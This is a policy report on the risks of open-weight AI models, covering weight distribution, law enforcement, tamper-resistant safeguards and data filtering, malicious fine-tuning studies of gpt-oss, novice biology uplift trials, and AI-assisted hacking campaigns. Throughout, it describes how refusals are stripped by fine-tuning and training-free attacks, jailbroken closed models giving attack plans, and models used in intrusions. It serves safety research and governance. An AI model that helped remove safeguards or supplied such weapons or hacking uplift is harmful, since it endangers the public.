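Most people get open-weight models from a few large platforms, which can delete files but currently leave a lot up. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop them from refusing requests.

Deleting a model from a hosting platform stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies. Anyone who has a copy can upload it to a mirror, a second site that offers the same file, perhaps in a country whose courts won't order its removal. Downloaders can also pass pieces of the file directly to one another over a peer-to-peer network, which has no central server to shut down. Size is not much of an obstacle. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up about 1.4 terabytes in compressed form, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes a little over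 three hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection.

Removing a model from a platform will still stop curious people who don't know where else to look, and it works best in the first hours, when few people have the file. A platform that requires an account may also have a list of who downloaded the model before it was removed, which could give investigators somewhere to start. A competent attacker can avoid both the removal and the record by using a mirror.

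### The machines a large model needs

Copying a very large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and at 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes. Storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantisation, reduces this in proportion, usually with some loss of quality. For speed, the weights should be in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's B300 GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has up to about 2.3 terabytes.

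| Bits per weight | Memory for 2.8 trillion weights | Eight-GPU servers needed | Memory for 120 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 3 | 240 gigabytes |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 2 | 120 gigabytes |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 1 | 60 gigabytes |

These figures are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for each conversation.

RUSI estimates that eight B300s or the equivalent, for running Kimi K3, would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. By the arithmetic above, they could hold the model only if its weights were stored at about four bits each. The purchase price rules out most individuals, but the rent comes to less than £50 an hour. If the hardware could be rented for a single week, it would cost under £8,000, which an extortion gang could easily afford.

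Users who can't buy the machines needed to run a model, or use an employer's or a university's, must go through a cloud company, a GPU rental specialist or an inference provider. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A government could require these companies to check customers' identities, keep records and cut off known offenders. That would give it some control over individual uses after the weights were public, which critics of open release sometimes describe as impossible.

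How much the company can see depends on what it sells. An inference provider receives the prompts, while a company that rents out bare machines may know only who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used. Some providers also offer private inference, in which the customer's prompt is sent encrypted to a protected machine and only the software inside can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI has begun testing it, though specialist providers handle a tiny share of traffic. Private inference would stop the host's staff from reading logs, but it could still allow filters. The hardware certifies exactly which software is running, so a regulator could in principle require the software to include a classifier and check the certificate for it.

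Hosts may also be careless or dishonest. Miller describes how the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, disconnected three providers. Such a service can therefore cut off hosts, but those hosts could still sell directly to customers who didn't mind.

These controls don't reach smaller models at all. According to the Atlantic Council, more than thirty new laptops will have up to 128 gigabytes of memory and can run models of about 120 billion weights without connecting to an outside service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that companies are compressing models to run on smartphones, and expects criminal exploitation to grow along with consumer applications. Even for a giant model, limited memory is more a barrier to speed than to running the model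 at all, because software can keep most of the weights in cheaper memory or read them from disk. Each answer would then take too long for someone running thousands of scam conversations, but a person who needed a few pages of advice might put up with the wait.

Controls on data centres protect only against capabilities that small models lack, and ordinary hacking may no longer be one of them. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes an attacker who gave vague, unskilled prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let the AI find vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and collect the data. The newsletter argues that he could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6 on his own hardware. This is an expert's judgement, not a test result, but if it is right, controls on data centres would do little to stop hackers like him.

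### Investigating and punishing the user

Criminal law still applies to users after a model's weights are published, and the police can sometimes act before anyone gets hurt. In Britain, for example, preparing an act of terrorism is itself an offence. Finding the person and proving what they did is difficult.

RUSI argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models, so that guidance and working relationships are in place before serious criminals use the models routinely. The main statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, governs when the authorities may intercept communications, obtain records of them and hack into devices. Many of its powers work through telecommunications operators, which the government can require to help. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 widened the definition of such operators to include anyone who controls or provides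 a system outside the UK that another person uses to offer a telecommunications service to people in the UK.

That wording might cover a foreign data centre whose machines an inference provider rents to serve British customers, but only if answering prompts counts as a telecommunications service. The new definition doesn't mention AI, so a detective who wants a suspect's prompts from a foreign host may not know whether he can use this route. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government has since sought a more direct route, proposing a clause in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power could reach developers and hosts, but not someone running a model at home.

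To investigate him, police would need a search warrant or permission to hack his computer, and either requires them to suspect him first. That suspicion has to come from outside the model, such as from a payment, an order for materials, or a friend who reports him. So the claim that no regulator can reach individual uses is nearly true of prevention on private hardware, much less true of rented machines, and wrong about punishment. A court can convict someone of a crime he planned with a private model, though the police may not be able to bring him to court. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes recommendations for a taskforce to record how criminal groups use AI, and for a new working group at Europol.

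Punishment can deter a lot of crime even when it is unreliable, provided the criminal has something to lose. Suppose a fraudster expects to make £50,000 and would pay £500,000 to stay out of prison. The crime stops being worthwhile once his chance of conviction passes 10%. If better policing raises that chance from 5% to 15%, a rational fraudster gives up, even though he would still have an 85% chance of escaping conviction. The same improvement does nothing to deter a man who expects to die in his attack. The police have to stop him beforehand, and private hardware hinders that work most.

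Distance weakens deterrence even for people who want to stay out of prison. RUSI cites a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud until OpenAI disrupted it. A British prison sentence threatens its members only if somebody in Cambodia will arrest them. Spies working for a foreign state have even less to fear. Anthropic identified a Russian-speaking operator whose group stole data from Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Anthropic's findings match public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking unit of the Russian state. No British or American court can punish the operator while his own government protects him. Anthropic could close his accounts, but if he had run an open-weight model on a Russian server, its developer would have had no accounts to close.

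## Whether safeguards can be made to survive modification

A safeguard on a downloaded model has to be in the weights, because the user can switch off everything else. If developers could build in one that nobody could remove, publishing a model would be much less risky, because it would still refuse to help someone attack a hospital even when no one was monitoring its use.

A little fine-tuning removes the refusals that developers train into models today. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number of deliberately altered models on Hugging Face at about 7,000, most of a year before CBS News searched the site.

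Those models also show why a safeguard may not help much even if it is expensive to remove, since one person can remove it and everyone else can download the result. If removal cost $200,000 and 10,000 people used the altered model, that would be $20 per user. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the altered model, not just a typical criminal.

### Making a model hard to retrain

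Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many fine-tuning steps it takes to bring back the unwanted behaviour. Each step adjusts the model's weights using one small batch of examples.

Some defences add training meant to make later alteration harder. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, trains the model until the patterns of activity that a harmful question produces in its layers look like random noise, so that fine-tuning has less to build on. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the patterns for harmful text in an unrelated direction while holding those for ordinary text in place.

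*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a more elaborate method called Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). It also starts by scrambling the internal patterns. It then simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. The paper called TAR the first method to stay robust under the kind of deliberate attack it considered.

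In reported results, a model with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of these tests on the models the developers had released. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the original model without RepNoise. TAR also failed in some runs when only the random element changed. The worst run matters more than the average because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

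Other small changes also had large effects, such as running the same training with different software or rewording the standard text around each test question. Some methods meant to make a model unlearn dangerous material had left that material easy to recover. The researchers don't conclude that such defences are worthless, since they may still make attacks harder in some cases.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds the same gap across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other people, the best defences last several hundred training steps, and the ones that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

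### What a durability test has to include

Part of the trouble is that the developers of each defence chose their own test. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common one and applied it to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of the same Llama model that other researchers had hardened in different ways. The test subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings tried for each kind.

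All 21 models, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after at least one kind of tampering. The scale measures how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers dangerous requests.

These scores count only altered models that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the results would have overstated the danger. Heavy tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful, and a test that measures only willingness would rate it as very dangerous. Safeguards can do similar damage, so a sound test also measures how much ability the model loses when they are added.

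Attackers can also defeat safeguards without fine-tuning, and doing so may be easier. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, tested three open-weight models against techniques that involve no further training. One of the models had been trained for safety from the start, and another had a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The techniques substantially increased harmful answers. A developer who reports only how many steps of fine-tuning a model withstands therefore leaves out some of the easiest attacks.

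A sound test would state what resources the attacker has and what they are allowed to do. People who didn't build the defence would then attack it, adapting their methods to its weaknesses, and report their most successful attempt. The result would still be only a lower bound on the danger, because someone may find a better attack after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

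### Leaving the knowledge out

The other family of defences tries to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. The leading example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material. They trained one model on all of this text. For the others, they first filtered out text related to biological threats.

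The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on biological threats and related subjects. About 92% of the web documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then examined the rest and removed those it scored as dangerous. It should keep harmless pages that the blocklist might flag, such as one about washing hands in hospitals. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

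In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version used the classifier only in the second phase, which reduced removals there to 4.96%.

To see what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The team found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge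 outside biology.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge that had been filtered out of the models' training data. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The paper estimates that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test. This is useful because a company that adapts a model for its own business may otherwise remove a safeguard accidentally.

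The difference probably comes from how much knowledge each method leaves in the model. Training a finished model to refuse, or to scramble certain patterns, tends to leave most of what it has learned intact, and a little more training can undo the change. A filtered model has much less knowledge to recover. The team also tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents that taught false biology, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess.

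### Getting the knowledge back

The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at very little extra cost. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting the right text to train on. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000, and a collection that taught people to make real weapons would presumably need rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

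If they are right about the text, filtering most hinders the people whom a model would help most. A novice working alone could not assemble the material, whereas a state weapons programme could but already employs people who know the subject. The novice might hope that somebody else would restore the knowledge and publish the resulting model, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed. But people remove refusals for many reasons, many of them innocent, and far fewer would have a reason to compile a library on pathogens and give away the model they trained on it. This argument depends on people's motives, so one person with unusual motives would be enough to defeat it.

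An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without retraining the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defense the paper tested withstood an attacker who both supplied the text and retrained the model.

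They reply that someone who can find the right text could read it himself, so the model would give him little uplift. That is only partly convincing. A novice may find a paper he can't understand, and a model that explained it would help him. On the other hand, *Open Technical Problems* points out that experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their own field. A model with no grounding in biology might search badly too, but its authors knew of no direct test of this in large models.

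The measured resistance may be less reliable than it looked. Domenic Rosati, who led RepNoise, has since questioned whether removing information can guarantee anything about how fast a model relearns it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a short test of 293 steps on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Afterwards, the unfiltered model answered 60.0% of new questions correctly and the strictly filtered model answered 45.3%, so filtering seemed to have helped.

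They then repeated the test after making a change to the weights that took little compute and, in principle, left each model's answers unchanged. The filtered model then reached 54.0%. When they used the same kind of change to slow down the unfiltered model, it reached only 42.7% and looked more resistant than the filtered model in its original form, even though no text had been removed from its training data. At least some of the original gap therefore depended on how the released weights represented the model, which an attacker can change.

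A simplified example shows how a single fine-tuning step can give a model a capability it completely lacked. Suppose that X is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is always X. A model with a single weight, a, gives the answer aX. If its developer releases it with a = 0, it always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One fine-tuning step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, after which every answer is right.

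Real language models are far more complicated, and the experiment on them was small. It ran each attack three times, for far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and results typically varied by two to five percentage points. Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account, which is more than three short runs can show. They conclude more carefully that filtering can still be useful, but that a model that lacks information won't necessarily be slow to learn it. For now, the 10,000-step figure is best read as the result of one set of attacks on one set of models, mostly by the people who built the defence.

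### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic and other harmful text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Facts about a virus, by contrast, are precise and come from a small share of the documents. If that is right, filtering can't make a refusal permanent, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to make trained values permanent.

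Filtering the training data can't do much about hacking either. An extortionist wants a program that finds files, encrypts them and copies itself to other machines on the network. Backup software searches for files, disk encryption locks them, and the tools that companies use to install updates copy programs from one machine to another. A developer who removed every document that taught these skills would have a model that was bad at programming, which is one of the main things people want models for. If the developer removed only documents about attacks, the model would still have most of the skills it needed to work out an attack. Even those documents have legitimate uses, because security staff have to understand a flaw before they can fix it.

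*Open Technical Problems* lists this overlap between offence and defence as an open question. It also reports that filtering works better for a whole scientific or engineering domain than for a niche topic within one. Many developers can accept losing a whole domain in biology because most of their customers never ask about virology, though the model would be less useful to a vaccine laboratory. For hacking, the equivalent domain is programming, which a general-purpose model cannot do without. A developer could still try to weaken a model's hacking skills by other means before release, but would have to rely on the kind of training that others have usually managed to undo.

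Even for biology, filtering that works in a small model may not work in a large one. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, which the team never trained to compete with the best models of their size. A larger model may learn more from each document, so a few that slip through the filter could matter more. It might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a 2025 open-weight model more capable than the *Deep Ignorance* models, but *Open Technical Problems* reports that a later evaluation found the filtering ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the method or its execution was at fault.

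### What a developer can honestly claim

Developers have said little about any of this. *Open Technical Problems* reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in passages ranging from a sentence to a full section, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after deliberate harmful fine-tuning. The other developers may have done more than they documented. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers software for testing models with and without their safeguards, also found no public sign that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing how their models behave after someone removes the safeguards.

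Qi and colleagues suggest that the way testers certify safes is a better model for such claims. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. People understand that the safe can still be broken into, and a jeweller can decide whether 15 minutes is long enough for the police to arrive.

The developer of a filtered model could make the same kind of claim about biology. The developer might say that outside testers, using a stated budget, collection of text and range of methods, could not raise the model's score on a particular test above a certain level. The developer would also have to say that the model can still use material someone supplies, and list the attacks the testers didn't try. Such a claim would give some reason to think that a novice will get less help from the model, at least until someone publishes a version with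 the knowledge restored.

For hacking, and for any capability that only a trained refusal holds back, the evidence supports a much weaker claim: the model as released refuses a certain share of harmful requests. Those refusals protect against careless users and those who don't bother to look for an altered copy. They are no reason to think publication is safe, because anyone with a serious plan will use a version that doesn't refuse. The developer therefore has to judge the release by what that version can do.

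## Testing what a model can do for a malicious user once its safeguards are gone

To work out how much harm an altered copy would add, the developer has to choose a particular threat, test the model with its safeguards removed, and compare the results with what attackers can already do by other means. The developer also has to consider whether high test scores would lead to more successful attacks.

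### Choosing the attack and the attacker

Hacking is too broad a category to test, because it includes tasks as different as finding a flaw in someone's software and writing a malicious program. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often lump these tasks together.

Test results also depend on which attacker the testers have in mind. A model that explains basic laboratory technique might help a novice a great deal but be useless to a state weapons programme, whose staff already know it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is about profiling likely attackers before a model is released. It cites Anthropic's admission that, even after extensive evaluations, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help "moderately-resourced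 state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Testers who considered only novices could easily have missed that possibility.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but understood machine learning, could gather specialist data, and could spend at least a million dollars on computing.

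The researchers first retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version, with web access, to be as good as possible at the biology relevant to weapons, and another at hacking.

The biology tests covered planning, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. The hacking tests used problems from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They also used five simulated networks, where the model had to complete a long sequence of steps.

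For comparison, the researchers ran the biology tests on three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and on a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. That version represented what an attacker might get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

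The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

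Training for hacking achieved very little. The altered model never beat o3, and neither model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, or giving up on a promising approach, none of which is specific to hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 tries at each professional-level problem to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many tries, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

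OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to that decision.

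This test was far more informative than counting refusals. However, the researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have understated what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, because they had little specialist data and used simple tools.

Another weakness of the comparison with o3 is that people could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI could monitor. If monitoring would have caught many people who tried to misuse it, o3's scores overstate what attackers could already do.

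The study also helps explain why filtering the training data of gpt-oss seemed to achieve so little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by only about half, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all of the relevant material. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way.

### Comparing a release with what people already have

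Kapoor and colleagues offer a more general, six-step method for assessing marginal risk. They apply it to sexual images made of real people without their consent, which people were already using open-weight image generators to produce on a large scale by 2024.

The first step is to identify the threat and the people behind it. In this case, they are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexualised images of people they know or of public figures. The second step is to ask how much of this would happen without open-weight models. A good deal already did, since people had used Photoshop for years and a single Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

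The third step is to look at existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them. But the software had spread too widely for anyone to control.

The fourth step is to assess what open-weight models add to this. Someone can fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person and share the result for people with no picture-editing skills to use. The developer of a closed generator can block such requests, but users of an open-weight one can easily get around its restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real cases with identifiable victims.

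The fifth step considers how defenders could respond to the extra risk. Many image generators run on a phone or a laptop, so preventing people from getting general-purpose ones is not feasible. Platforms can still remove models tailored for abuse, along with the images, and legislators can punish those who make and share them. The last step is to state the uncertainties. Even if future models had safeguards that nobody could remove, existing models would stay in use, and abusers can share images on encrypted or anonymous services.

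They conclude that open-weight models add considerably to this harm and that it is hard to defend against. The analysis is from early 2024, and laws and platform rules may have changed since, but the models available then still work. The attacker needs no laboratory or unusual skill, because the model makes the whole image. For this harm, governance can now only try to limit distribution and punish offenders.

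Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same method to finding software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new models too.

Researchers who skip steps can end up arguing about different questions. One shows that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another replies that the same information is on the internet. Both may be right, but neither has measured what the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but they are not enough to show that open-weight models had increased the risk.

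The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of publication against the risk and covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### When the baseline moves

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by pointing to what other companies had already published. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this approach relies on "a moving target" and on OpenAI's internal rules, with no outside oversight. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

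A moving baseline is dangerous because small increases in risk compound. Suppose that someone planning a mass-casualty attack has a 0.02% chance of success with today's tools, and that each new release raises that chance by a quarter over the previous one. No release looks alarming compared with the one before it, but after 21 releases the chance is over 2%, more than a hundred times what it was. At one release a month, this would take less than two years. If there are 200 attempts a year and the tolerance is one success a century, governance would then have to stop more than 99.75% of attempts, up from 75%.

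The figures are invented, but Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem in their own method. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a high or critical level of danger without a clear jump at any single release.

Defenders of open release have a good reply when the decision concerns a single model. If a new model can do only what people can already do cheaply with another download, publishing it harms nobody. Tse and colleagues likewise call the added risk minimal when an open-weight model replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

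The argument holds for true duplicates, but companies usually publish a new model because it is better than the old ones at something. The argument also depends on whether closed models count as accessible. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, people the closed model's provider would have banned gain an ability they didn't have.

The number of such people depends on how well the provider's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes a test that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026. Its investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If closed models already help users plan bombings, an open-weight model that does the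 same adds less risk than a critic might suppose. This result can't be applied to biological weapons, where closed developers concentrate their strictest filters.

A comparison made at release can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues note that downstream users may fine-tune a model in ways that further weaken its protections, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model can still be jailbroken. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

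Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A developer deciding whether to publish has good reason to ask what the model adds to those already available. A government that wants to know whether its police can still cope needs a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any of the models existed. OpenAI's High threshold is fixed, although OpenAI wrote it and can change it. gpt-oss passed both the comparison with existing models and the fixed threshold. A later model might add little to existing models but exceed the threshold, and its developer could truthfully claim to have made little difference while the total risk kept rising.

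### Novices in a laboratory

Biology tests like those OpenAI used measure whether a model can answer questions. Someone trying to make a pathogen also has to choose materials, handle cells and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do this kind of lab work.

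The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless one. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

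The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people finished in either group that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with the models cutting completions by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

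Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

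The researchers also built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which they had not planned to do before seeing the data. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This ratio should not be multiplied across a sequence of tasks. For completing all three core tasks, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

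An increase of that size would make the problem harder but not fundamentally different. Suppose again that there are 200 attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and that governance has to stop 97.5% of them. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.32 raises the required share to 98.1%, and multiplying it by 2.35 raises it to 98.9%. Police who had only just met the original requirement would no longer stop enough attempts, though those who had comfortably exceeded it might.

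The trial can't be used to forecast attacks. A novice planning a real attack wouldn't be given a stocked laboratory, but he might have more than eight weeks and be more determined than a student volunteer. The participants also had trouble getting what they needed from the models, which often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group grew less confident during the trial that the models were helping them.

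The trial's most serious limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since caught up with closed ones that came out after the trial. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. A better model might get the genetic sequences right and remove the obstacle that held many participants back, or it might leave the manual work just as hard. Finding out would require another trial, so this one is weak evidence that today's models are safe to publish and no evidence that they are dangerous.

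### From hacking tests to a hacking campaign

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability without a laboratory, and their conclusions have changed quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. They said their low estimate of the risk assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In 2025, less than a year before GLM-5.2 appeared, Wallace and colleagues could not get gpt-oss through a simulated network.

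The safety nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons). An attacker who got the same response would not need to remove any refusals. CAISI likewise found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop ways to exploit software flaws.

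A model that scores well on separate tasks may not be good at carrying out a whole attack. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular found a larger gap. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of leading closed models on self-contained tasks, but it solved none of the challenges in a set of long scenarios, where GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 knew the techniques well enough but had trouble sustaining a long chain of dependent steps.

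Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of a stronger successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

A model's weakness at long attacks matters less when a person directs the work. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a spying campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group attacked high-value targets using ARTEX, along with DeepSeek and another commercial language model. ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a model tools such as a command line and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents.

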